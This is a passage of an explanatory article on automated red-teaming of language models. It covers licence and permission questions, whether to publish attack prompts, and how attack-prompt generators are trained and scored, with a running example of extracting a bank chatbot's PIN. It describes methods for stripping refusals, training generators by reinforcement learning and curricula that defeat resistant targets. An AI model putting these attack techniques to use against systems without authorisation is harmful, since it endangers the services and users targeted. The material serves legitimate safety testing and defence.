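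One argument for a more lenient reading is that many of the prompts contain nothing harmful themselves. Several clauses also depend on intent. Meta bans content "intended to incite or promote violence", for example, whereas a tester wants to learn whether the chatbot would refuse to write such content. The ban on removing safety measures also refers to functions "disabled by Meta", which suggests that Meta had its own safeguards in mind and not those of every target model. Finally, users must disclose the known dangers of their AI systems to end users, which they can hardly do without testing for them.

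The lenient reading is convincing for the bank's PIN and for tests of rudeness or bias. For malware or weapons, the strict reading fits the wording better, especially under Llama 4. Testers can make their use easier to defend by starting from a pretrained Llama without Meta's instruction tuning, because it has fewer refusals to remove. They can also keep the target's harmful replies out of their training data and anything they publish.

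In its FAQ, Meta invites researchers, academic institutions and government agencies to contact it if the licence or policy prohibits their project, or if they need clarification, and promises to consider requests case by case. This suggests that Meta doesn't regard research as exempt by default, but expects to approve some projects that the policy would otherwise forbid. A group that plans to publish should get Meta's answer in writing before training.

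According to the same FAQ, Meta can't see the inputs or outputs of models that people download and run elsewhere, so it would learn of a breach mainly from publications, complaints or the user. A published paper describes what its authors did, which leaves academic testers more exposed than people who secretly use the model for real attacks.

The Falcon policy is easier for testers to follow because two of its bans concern harm to people. The ban on false information applies only when the purpose is to harm others, which isn't a tester's purpose. The ban on disparaging others has no such condition, but a message sent to a chatbot in a private test is unlikely to defame or harass anyone. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences contain no such bans, so a tester using a model under either one has only to obey the law and respect the rights of the target's owner.

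This difference probably matters when choosing a base model. Padmakumar and colleagues chose to start from a safety-trained Qwen3-8B over an "uncensored" model, and the Qwen3 licence let them retrain it without anyone's approval. The same experiment on a safety-trained Llama 4 would have fallen under the clause on removing safety measures.

Another Llama 4 clause forbids using the model to interact with third-party tools or models "designed to generate unlawful content". A bank's customer-service bot clearly isn't one, but another party's generator trained to write criminal requests might be, so the clause could apply if a tester uses Llama 4 as the judge or the target. Using a judge with a permissive licence would avoid the doubt.

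### The permissions one project needs

Suppose a team at an American university wants to test the bank's bot. It collects 10,000 candidate messages and uses a closed OpenAI model to label each one as likely or unlikely to extract the PIN. It then trains Llama 3.1 on the labelled data to write prompts, sends them to the bank's live service, and publishes them. No single licence covers all of these steps, so the team needs permission from several parties.

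- **Meta.** The Llama 3.1 licence covers training and running the generator, as long as the team follows the use policy. That policy also forbids collecting private information about people without the necessary rights, so the team should use test accounts with invented customers in case the bot reveals more than its PIN. It forbids passing off outputs as human-written to deceive others, too. If the bank's staff take over difficult chats, the team should arrange for them to know which ones are tests.
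- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its own. The labels are outputs. A generator that only attacks a bank's bot doesn't compete with ChatGPT in any ordinary sense, but it is a language model, and the team can't be certain that OpenAI would agree. OpenAI's business terms have made an exception for classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute. That would help a team that trained a private judge on the labels, though it wouldn't clearly cover a generator trained with that judge.
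- **The bank.** An online service's terms commonly forbid automated access and attempts to get around security. The team needs written authorisation that names the accounts, dates and number of messages, and sets out what happens to any secrets the bot reveals.
- **The bank's AI supplier.** If the bot runs on another company's closed model, that company's usage policy binds the bank, and a few thousand adversarial messages could trigger its abuse monitoring. The bank should check before the test begins, since its own account is at risk.
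- **Permission to publish.** The bank may want time to fix the bot first, and its authorisation should include a publication date. The Llama licence attaches its main publishing duties to the model and its derivatives, so a file of prompts doesn't need a "Built with Llama" label. The team should still record which model wrote the prompts, because a licensee who trains another model on them has to follow the naming rule.

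Publishing the generator would add duties. Its weights, including a LoRA adapter that works only with Llama, are probably a derivative of Llama 3.1, so the team would have to supply the licence and notice file, display "Built with Llama", and start the generator's name with "Llama". The team would also be distributing a model trained on OpenAI's labels, which makes the question about competing models more pressing.

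The team could remove two of these uncertainties by building on Qwen3 and having another openly licensed model write the labels. It would still need the bank's consent whichever generator it chose, and breaking the bank's terms is likely to be the project's most serious legal risk.

### Protection for good-faith testers

Owners of a target sometimes refuse permission or don't answer. Researchers who test anyway may lose their accounts or face legal action, even if they report everything they find. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies commit to a "safe harbour" for independent testing. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing problems. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from account suspension for prompts that look like misuse.

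The technical part of the proposal matters for automated testing because a generator sends large numbers of messages that look like attacks. The proposal also has to deal with people who would falsely claim to be researchers to keep their accounts. Asking testers to register beforehand would make such claims harder, but it would let a company choose its own critics. To reduce that problem, Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent reviewers decide who qualifies.

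A company's promise not to act against researchers who attack its models would protect them only from that company. If OpenAI made such a promise, a bank could still object to an attack on its bot, even if the bot runs on an OpenAI model.

The US Justice Department offered a narrower protection in 2022, when it announced that it would not bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. Extracting a PIN fits the description of security research well, but testing whether the bot gives worse service to customers with foreign names fits it much less clearly, though it may be just as important to the public. Written consent from the target's owner is still much better protection than either the proposal or the policy.

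### Whether to publish prompts and weights

Even a team with every permission has to decide how much to release. If it publishes only an attack success rate, nobody else can check whether the judge counted failures sensibly or whether the prompts were near-copies of one another, and developers of other models can't use the results. But publishing the working prompts helps people who want to misuse the target model, until its developer fixes the weaknesses.

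Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) released a great deal of material with *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. Their method, WildTeaming, starts from real conversations in which users tried to get past chatbots' safety rules. The team identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 prompts, then used GPT-4 to look for more in a much larger set. They grouped the resulting instances, about 105,000 in all, into 5,688 distinct tactics. An existing model, such as Mixtral or GPT-4, then combines several tactics to rewrite a plain harmful request, and filters remove rewrites that are off topic or have lost their harmful intent.

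WildTeaming therefore needs no trained generator. Against GPT-4 it succeeded on 79.9% of test goals, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%. It found more varied attacks than PAIR, scoring 60.1 to PAIR's 44.9 on a measure that rewards finding up to five distinct successful attacks in 30 attempts.

The paper by Jiang and colleagues links to public code, models and data. The main dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 262,000 prompts with responses, and many of the prompts are harmless. Some of these harmless prompts are ordinary questions that resemble dangerous ones, and others imitate the style of a jailbreak without asking for anything harmful. The team included them so that a model trained on the data would learn to refuse harmful requests without refusing innocent ones.

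Experiments with the WildJailbreak dataset are good evidence that publication can help defenders. They compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one fine-tuned on a general dataset without refusals and the other on the same dataset plus 200,000 WildJailbreak examples. On held-out adversarial prompts, the attack success rate was 71.0% for the first model and 1.7% for the second. This test favours the second model because the same pipeline produced its training examples and the held-out prompts, but success also fell from 66.0% to 14.0% on a separate collection of jailbreaks. The score on MT-Bench, which tests general ability in conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29.

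The harmless prompts were essential. A model trained on only the harmful part of the data refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on all the data. If a team released only its successful attacks, without harmless lookalikes, defenders would have much less useful data to train on.

Jiang and colleagues had another reason to publish. Public safety data contained few adversarial prompts, and in their tests the chat models trained on open data were generally easier to attack than Llama 3, whose training data Meta keeps private. Smaller developers rely on data that others release, while large companies can collect attacks from their own users, so withholding such data may widen the safety gap between them.

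SEAS, a 2024 project that trained a generator and its target against each other, also released its data. Neither case shows that every team should publish everything. WildTeaming took its tactics from conversations that were already public, so determined attackers could have found many of them anyway. A new set of prompts that works against one bank's live bot is more dangerous to release, at least until the bank fixes the bot, and less useful to other researchers.

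Releasing a generator's weights requires more caution than releasing its prompts. A developer can test a model against a fixed list of prompts and train it to refuse them, but anyone with the weights can keep generating new prompts and train the generator further against the repaired model. Releasing the weights also benefits other researchers more, since they can apply the same generator to their own models and compare results. Whether the danger outweighs the benefit depends largely on how much better the generator is than an ordinary model with good instructions.

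A team has intermediate choices. It can publish its training code and judge while holding back the weights, or describe the kinds of attack that worked and give a few harmless examples. It can give the full prompt file to the target's developer immediately and to everyone else after a fix. It can also require people to identify themselves before downloading, as Meta does with Llama 4 by asking for a full legal name, date of birth and organisation. Such a check won't stop someone who lies or copies the file, but it creates a record and discourages casual misuse.

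The university team could reasonably give the bank the complete results first, then publish the judge, the prompts with the PIN and other secrets removed, and enough harmless examples for others to train on. The team could keep the weights private unless other researchers had a specific need for them. If the generator is a Llama model, keeping the weights private would also avoid most of the duties that come with distributing a derivative model.

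## How the generator is trained

Once a tester has a model whose licence suits the project, the work usually follows the same loop:

1. Choose a starting model.
2. Write down the test goals, meaning the failures to look for.
3. Have the generator write prompts for those goals.
4. Send the prompts to the target and collect its replies.
5. Score the replies.
6. Update the generator so that it writes more prompts like the ones that worked, and go back to step 3.

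Studies differ most in how they update the generator. In 2023 and 2024, two teams gathered successful prompts in a few large batches and fine-tuned the generator on them. Recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, which updates the generator after every small batch of attempts.

### The starting model

To build a chat model, developers train a base model to continue text, then teach it to follow instructions, and then add safety training so that it refuses some requests. They often publish both the base model and the finished chat model, so a tester can start from either.

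A base model rarely refuses, but it doesn't respond reliably when asked for a test prompt. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore began by fine-tuning the original LLaMA on fewer than 4,000 ordinary questions and answers. An instruction-tuned model can write usable prompts straight away, which matters because RL needs some early successes. However, most such models have also had safety training, so they may refuse to write an attack.

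Some studies first remove the model's refusals so that it will write attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues found that their safety-trained Qwen3-8B learned to write attacks without that step.

Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good generator. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) compared models with and without refusals before any attack training, then used RL to train some of the models that still had them. Each generator sent single messages to GPT-4.1, with goals from a held-out part of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests.

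| Generator | ASR before attack training (%) | ASR after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model | 0.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with refusals removed | 22.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | 14.1 | – |

Removing refusals barely changed the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's score. A model that will write attacks still needs training to learn which ones get past GPT-4.1. The reasoning model scored zero, probably because such models often identify the task as adversarial while reasoning and hold back, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observed. RL overcame this within about ten steps. The comparison doesn't show whether a model without refusals would have learned faster, since the team did not train those models.

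### From goals to training prompts

For the bank's bot, the goal is to get it to reveal the PIN. A generator given that same goal ten thousand times will tend to write similar messages, so testers vary the input.

Padmakumar and colleagues took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. Most of the training goals were kinds of offensive content, such as insults, threats and profanity, but a few were unusual, such as product keys for Windows 10. For each goal, the team prompted a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, for 100 specific examples and 20 ways of disguising the request. A template then combined the goal, one example and one disguise into an instruction for the generator, so each goal could yield up to 2,000 instructions.

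The team used 36,220 of these instructions to train the generator, 100 to choose between versions of it (validation), and 1,000 to test it on the same goals. Another 29,400 covered goals that the generator never saw in training. These goals posed a different kind of problem, mostly involving code, such as malware and programs that import nonexistent packages.

The method needs no human-written attack prompts, and a tester can apply it to a new goal by describing the goal in words. But someone should read the large model's output. For some of the unseen goals, the expansion changed the goal so much that the generator's messages targeted one failure while the scorer checked for another, so every generator scored zero on those goals, however good its messages were.

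Most studies send the target one message and score one reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained their generators on conversations of up to three turns, in which the generator reads each reply before it writes the next message. The judge scores every turn separately, so a good third message earns credit even if the target refused the first. With up to five turns at test time, the trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen reached 90.0% on AdvBench, compared with 79.1% for the single-message version. The untrained model gained even more from the extra turns, rising from 23.3% to 59.1%, so some of the trained model's score in the longer test comes from having more attempts rather than from greater skill.

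### Supervised training in rounds

MART, a paper from Meta and the University of Illinois, used the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as both generator and target. The training data came from about 2,400 human-written adversarial prompts, each with a topic and a style, with roughly 700 set aside for testing. The generator learned from the rest to read one prompt and write another on the same topic in the same style.

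Each round then began with prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers. The generator wrote variations on them, the target answered, and a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) scored the answers for safety. When a variation drew an unsafe answer, the team paired it with the prompt it came from and added the pair to the generator's training data. They also trained the target on its own answers that were both safe and helpful, so the generator faced a harder target in the next round.

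After four rounds, the share of the target's answers to the test prompts that the reward model judged unsafe had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8%. Human annotators saw a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The generator kept pace with the target at first and then fell behind. The share of its new prompts that succeeded against the current target was 29.7%, 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2% in the four rounds. Ge and colleagues report that once this rate was near 10%, they had trouble collecting enough successful prompts to train another round.

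They also tried a version without training, in which a fixed model wrote prompts from a few examples. It found the fewest failures of the methods they compared. Perez and colleagues had found few-shot prompting almost as good as supervised fine-tuning, but their target stayed the same. A fixed generator is probably at a greater disadvantage when the target keeps changing.

MART's generator learned only from prompts that worked, while *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used the failures. The team built both generator and target from the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. In each of three rounds, they gave the generator 5,000 sets of three example prompts, and it wrote five new prompts for each set. The target answered every prompt five times, and a safety classifier labelled the 125,000 answers. From these the team assembled about 4,800 pairs for the generator, each with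 one prompt that had worked and one that hadn't, both written from the same examples.

Diao and colleagues trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the average of this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(p_1 \mid s)}{\pi_{old}(p_1 \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(p_0 \mid s)}{\pi_{old}(p_0 \mid s)}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the set of examples, $p_1$ the prompt that worked and $p_0$ the one that failed. The probability that last round's generator writes $p_1$ is $\pi_{old}(p_1 \mid s)$, and $\pi_\theta(p_1 \mid s)$ is the same probability for the generator in training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the difference between the two logarithms. At the start of a round the two generators are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69.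 If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of $p_1$ while halving that of $p_0$, the loss falls to about 0.63.

With both MART and SEAS, the tester can collect all of a round's replies before the update begins. This is a practical advantage over RL, which needs the target to be available throughout.

Diao and colleagues tested every version of the generator against every version of the target:

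| ASR (%) | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before round 1 | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Generator after round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| Generator after round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| Generator after round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

If the generator stops training while the target continues, almost all of its attacks soon fail. The original generator's success rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1% as the target improved. The final generator succeeded in 74.0% of attempts against the final target, although it had trained only against earlier versions.

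SEAS also reports that ASR rose from 6.02% to 56.68% against Llama 3 70B Instruct, a much larger model that took no part in the training. SEAS calls this a "50.66% increase", but the figure is in percentage points, and the final rate is more than nine times the first.

MART's target model had little safety training before the first round, and the SEAS target had only what it learned from ordinary instruction data, so early attacks often succeeded. Attacks on the strongest models in 2026 succeed less often.

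### Reinforcement learning at NVIDIA

Padmakumar and colleagues' April 2026 study is a good example of training a generator with RL because it reports both what the generator learned and where the learning stopped.

For each training instruction, Qwen3-8B wrote five messages. A program extracted each message from the model's output and sent it to the target. A judge then assessed the reply using a rubric of five yes-or-no questions, where "yes" meant that the failure had occurred. Qwen3-235B-A22B had written the rubric for that goal. For the bank's bot, the questions might include whether the reply contains a four-digit number and whether it spells one out in words. The team also tried rubrics from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, found them about equally good, and chose Qwen's because its licence suits commercial use.

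The generator received a reward of 1 for a message that succeeded, 0 for one that failed, and −0.2 for malformed output from which the program couldn't extract a message. The penalty trains the generator to follow the format, because the program can only send the target a message it can extract.

On the goals used in training, the average attack success rate rose from 33.89% for the untrained Qwen3-8B to 85% for the best trained version. The untrained model's rate was already quite high because the instructions were so detailed. On unseen goals, the rate rose only from 20.87% to 29.35% for the same two models. These results aren't directly comparable, since the team scored the training goals with rubrics and the unseen ones with garak's detectors, which mostly search for fixed patterns. Even so, most of the gain seems to be specific to the training goals.

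Another version did better on unseen goals, at 37.8%. The team trained it against Qwen3-8B itself instead of Gemma-3-12b-it, the Google model used to train the 29.35% version. They had picked the Gemma version as best because it did best on validation, but validation covered only familiar goals. Three passes through the training data (epochs) also gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier, and the team suspects overfitting after the first epoch. A tester who expects new goals should therefore hold some goals out of training and use those to decide when to stop.

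Padmakumar and colleagues trained generators against three targets (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b-it and Mixtral-8x22B) and tested them on the first two. Training against one model generally helped against another. On familiar goals, generators trained against other models carried over less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B, but the team saw no such pattern on unseen goals. One possible explanation for the gap on familiar goals is that the generator, itself a Qwen3-8B, started out better at writing prompts that work on the same model, but the study doesn't test this. The evidence for carry-over is also slightly weaker because the team chose its best versions by their success against both test targets. All three targets are open-weight models, so the results don't establish how such a generator would do against a closed one.

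The team also acknowledges that it trained only one starting model and didn't deliberately train or test attacks in languages other than English. Nobody checked the successes by hand, and checking those for the code-related goals would have required security experts. Each result comes from a single run because the team lacked the computing time for more. A rise from 34% to 85% is too large to be due to chance, but a difference of a few points between two settings could be.

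### How one update works

Padmakumar and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator writes a group of messages from the same instruction, and the method compares each message's reward with the others in its group. The result is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of message $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation. Programs add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes messages with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

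Suppose the generator writes eight messages to the bank's bot. Two extract the PIN, five fail and one is malformed. With NVIDIA's rewards, the mean is

$$\mu = \frac{2 \times 1 + 5 \times 0 + 1 \times (-0.2)}{8} = 0.225$$

and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.775^2 + 5 \times 0.225^2 + 0.425^2}{8}} \approx 0.452$$

| Outcome | Messages | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
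| The bot reveals the PIN | 2 | 1 | 1.71 |
| The bot doesn't reveal it | 5 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Malformed output | 1 | −0.2 | −0.94 |

The update then raises the probability of every token in the two successful messages and lowers it for the tokens in the other six, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in a message gets the same credit, so a polite opening is reinforced as much as the sentence that extracted the PIN. Over many groups these errors in credit partly cancel out, which is one reason RL needs so many attempts.

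Bullwinkel and colleagues used two methods to keep the generator from changing too fast. Once a token in a successful message has become 20% more likely than it was when the generator wrote the message, the generator gets no further reward for raising that likelihood until the next batch. They also added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, much as Perez and colleagues had done.

Because the advantage depends only on comparisons within the group, adding the same amount to every reward does not change it. In early trials with one goal at a time, Padmakumar and colleagues also tried rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1 for malformed, failed and successful messages. In the example above, those rewards would give advantages of −1.02, −0.48 and 1.70, almost the same as before. The team found little difference between the two schemes, as expected with such similar advantages.

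Training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare. If one message in eight succeeds and the other seven fail in the correct format, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. This lets the generator learn from a single successful message, but it can also make the generator repeat itself. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, attributes the narrowing of attacks to the use of this within-group comparison with a reward for success alone.

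### When the target never fails

If all eight messages are well formed and all eight fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. The standard deviation is therefore also zero, so the program sets all eight advantages to zero and the generator doesn't change. This means the generator learns nothing from a target that withstands every message, however many groups the tester runs. The generator also doesn't change when all eight messages succeed.

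Malformed output can hide the fact that no prompts are succeeding. With seven well-formed failures and one malformed output, each well-formed failure gets an advantage of 0.38 and the malformed output gets −2.65. The generator changes, and its average reward will probably rise, but it learns only to follow the format. Testers should therefore track the success rate separately from the reward.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give a formula for how often a group is useful. If each message succeeds with probability $s$ and a group has $K$ messages, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

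$$1 - (1 - s)^K - s^K$$

| Chance that one message succeeds | Useful groups, 5 messages | Useful groups, 8 messages | Useful groups, 64 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 47% |
| 7% | 30% | 44% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 23% | 34% | 96% |

A bot that reveals its PIN in response to 7% of messages is a good target to train against. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight are wasted. Groups of 64 use eight times as many queries, and still only 6% of them are useful. These figures assume that every instruction has the same chance of success. If the successes cluster on a few easy goals, fewer groups are useful. NVIDIA's generator avoided this problem because it started with a success rate of about 34%, at which up to 87% of its groups of five would have been useful.

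Against recent closed models, a generator may realistically start with a success rate of zero. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen to write prompt injections against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, which were acting as agents in a simulated environment. They used PISmith, an RL method designed for cases where successes are scarce, but it didn't help because there were no successes at all. After training, the generator failed in all ten attempts on each of the 560 test cases, against both models. A competing method, which trains against a weak model and the strong one at the same time, also had a success rate of zero.

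The remedy that worked was to train the generator against increasingly resistant targets, moving to the next only when the generator could already beat it occasionally. The resulting generator succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The steps between targets have to be small enough, since the success rate against Terra was only 1.6% when the team skipped the intermediate target. A quick check before each new stage avoids much of the wasted training. The tester runs the current generator against the next target without training it, and picks an easier target if nothing succeeds.

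These results should make testers wary of an ASR of zero. Luna would have looked safe to anyone who trained the generator only against Luna, yet it failed on nearly every case once the generator had learned on easier models.

Partial credit can also get training started. The judge that Bullwinkel and colleagues used scores each reply between 0 and 1, and also scores the message itself for staying on the goal. Eight failed attempts then rarely receive identical scores, so the generator can learn from the differences. This probably helped their reasoning model, which began with an attack success rate of zero against GPT-4.1. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. If the eight scores differ only because the judge is slightly inconsistent, the generator trains on noise.

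The problem also appears when the generator and target train together. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both start from scratch, the target improves faster than the generator, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They solved this by training the generator alone first. MART had the same problem with supervised training when successful prompts ran short after its fourth round.

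### Hardware, time and queries

| Study | Generator | Processors | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 16 A100s | 4 rounds |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 16 H100s | About 15 hours per epoch; 3 epochs for the best version |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | 4 A100s | 200 steps when training only the generator |

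The A100 and the H100 are NVIDIA data-centre processors, and the H100 is newer. Padmakumar and colleagues used half of their processors to train the generator and the other half to run the judge. Training took three epochs of 15 hours each on 16 processors, or 720 processor-hours. That is a lot of computing for a university group, though Perez and colleagues used far more hardware for their RL runs in 2022.

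Bullwinkel and colleagues needed only one server because they used LoRA. LoRA reduces memory use in ordinary training, and it saves more in RL, where the penalty for drifting from the starting model requires a copy of that model for comparison. The program can switch off LoRA's added matrices to recover the starting model, so it doesn't need a second copy. The team also paid to use GPT-4.1 as both target and judge, so they didn't need a separate machine for the judge.

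When the target is a closed model, the number of queries may be a bigger constraint than computing hardware. NVIDIA's design uses 5 messages for each of 36,220 instructions, or about 181,000 messages per epoch and 543,000 over three epochs. Sending that many messages to a model on the team's own servers only takes time. With a closed model, the tester would have to pay for each message, wait for the provider's rate limits, and risk setting off its abuse monitoring. Bullwinkel and colleagues needed far fewer messages. If their batch size of four means four goals with eight messages each, 200 steps come to 6,400 messages, plus the calls to the judge. Their generator had a narrower task, since its goals came from one list and its target never changed. A generator for the bank's bot would have a similarly narrow task.

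A tester should also allow for failed runs. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety, some runs collapsed and produced very poor generators, for reasons the team couldn't explain. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of their joint-training method one at a time and ran each version three times. With some parts removed, the target's final ASR on one benchmark had a standard deviation of around 15 percentage points across runs. Anyone who wants to compare two training methods, rather than just obtain one working generator, should expect to run each method several times.

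## How prompts are scored and kept varied

A generator that extracts the bank's PIN with 95 of 100 messages has an attack success rate (ASR) of 95%, whether it found 95 different approaches or wrote one message 95 times. If it repeated one message, the tester has found only one weakness. The developer could fix that weakness in a day and the ASR would fall almost to zero, but the bot could still be vulnerable to approaches the generator never tried.

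### Why generators repeat themselves

RL trains a generator to earn the highest average reward. Suppose one message works 90% of the time and another 80%. A generator that alternates between them succeeds 85% of the time, while one that always writes the stronger message succeeds 90% of the time. If only success counts, the best strategy is to find the strongest message and write nothing else, which is why Perez and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both ran into mode collapse.

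In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how the narrowing develops. Tava used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the generator to attack Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and retrained the target after every second generator update. After 24 updates, the variety of attacks on any one goal had fallen to 61% to 63% of its starting level across the three runs, while the share of goals on which the first attempt succeeded against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, once to 1.66 times its starting level, so a tester who checked only the early updates would have missed the decline.

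A follow-up by Tava looked at why the attacks became less varied. From the first update onwards, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set the generator had written, so training on them narrowed the range of attacks it wrote. Attacks that closely resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure, which kept the range narrowing.

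Retraining the target delayed the generator's loss of variety. After 12 updates, the generator kept 89% of its variety against a retrained target and 50% against an unchanged one. A closed model usually stays the same while an outside tester trains against it, so the tester's prompts will probably lose variety sooner. Tava ran each condition only once, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

### Measuring variety

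Most recent studies measure variety with embeddings. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), and prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two prompts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The tester averages the similarity over every pair of prompts. Some papers report this average, so a lower score means more varied prompts. Others subtract it from 1 to get the mean cosine distance, so a higher score means more varied prompts.

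Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a generator sends the bank's bot four messages before training and four afterwards.

| Message | Vector | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to come from a manager | (1, 0) | 1 sent, fails | None sent |
| Asks for a translation of the bot's instructions | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 sent, works | 3 sent, all work |
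| Asks for a summary of the instructions | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 sent, works | 1 sent, works |
| Complains about a forgotten PIN | (0, 1) | 1 sent, fails | None sent |
| **ASR** | | 50% | 100% |
| **Mean cosine distance** | | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Before training, the six pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.63. After training, three pairs are identical and three have a similarity of 0.96, which gives an average of 0.98. The ASR has doubled, but the tester has learned nothing new because both successful messages exploit the bot's willingness to restate its instructions.

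The measure of variety has weaknesses. A generator can raise its score by padding its prompts with irrelevant text. The score also depends on which prompts the tester compares. If a generator uses one trick on ten different goals, its prompts look varied when the tester compares them all, but repetitive when the tester compares only those written for the same goal. Studies also use different embedding models, so a distance of 0.6 in one paper may not mean the same in another. Random text would score very well, so the variety score means little without the success rate.

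### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, changed what the generator aims for. Instead of maximising the reward, it should write each prompt with a probability proportional to the reward. They define the reward of a prompt $x$ as

$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log p_\psi(c=1 \mid x, y)\right]\right) \cdot p_{ref}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

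Here $y$ is a reply from the target, and $p_\psi(c=1 \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a safety classifier gives to the reply being toxic. $\mathbb{E}_y$ is an average over replies, for which the team used five. The probability that the starting model would write the prompt is $p_{ref}(x)$, and this factor favours natural language. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly each factor counts. Training minimises

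$$L(x) = \left(\log \frac{Z\,p_\theta(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the generator's probability of writing $x$ and $Z$ is a constant that the program learns. The loss is zero for every prompt only if $p_\theta(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is the proportional sampling the team wanted. Researchers call a model trained this way a generative flow network, or GFlowNet.

If we ignore the factor for natural language, and three prompts have toxicity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, RL that rewards only success would settle on the first. A GFlowNet with $\beta = 1$ would write them 50%, 44% and 6% of the time. The team used $\beta = 0.1$, which raises each score to the tenth power and changes the shares to about 76%, 24% and almost nothing.

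In theory, RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model should also spread its probability over several good prompts. In practice, much of the difference comes from how the GFlowNet explores. About half of its training prompts come from a store of earlier attempts, so it can keep learning from successful prompts it would no longer write.

Lee and colleagues then added a second stage. They collected every first-stage prompt that scored above set thresholds for toxicity and natural wording, and fine-tuned the original generator on that collection, weighting each prompt equally. The generator was a GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, which they had first tuned on 3,003 toxic prompts. The table shows how often its prompts drew toxic replies from Gemma-2b-it, the Google model it trained against, and from two Meta models not used in training.

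| Method | Gemma-2b-it (%) | Llama-2-7b-chat (%) | Llama-3-70b-instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the instructions, no training for this task | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on existing toxic prompts | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| RL for success | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RL with a reward for novelty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 |

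RL for success scored highest on Gemma because it wrote almost the same prompt every time, but that prompt failed on nine of the ten other models tested. RL with a novelty reward produced varied prompts that never worked. The two-stage method scored 13 percentage points lower than RL for success on Gemma, but its prompts worked on all ten other models.

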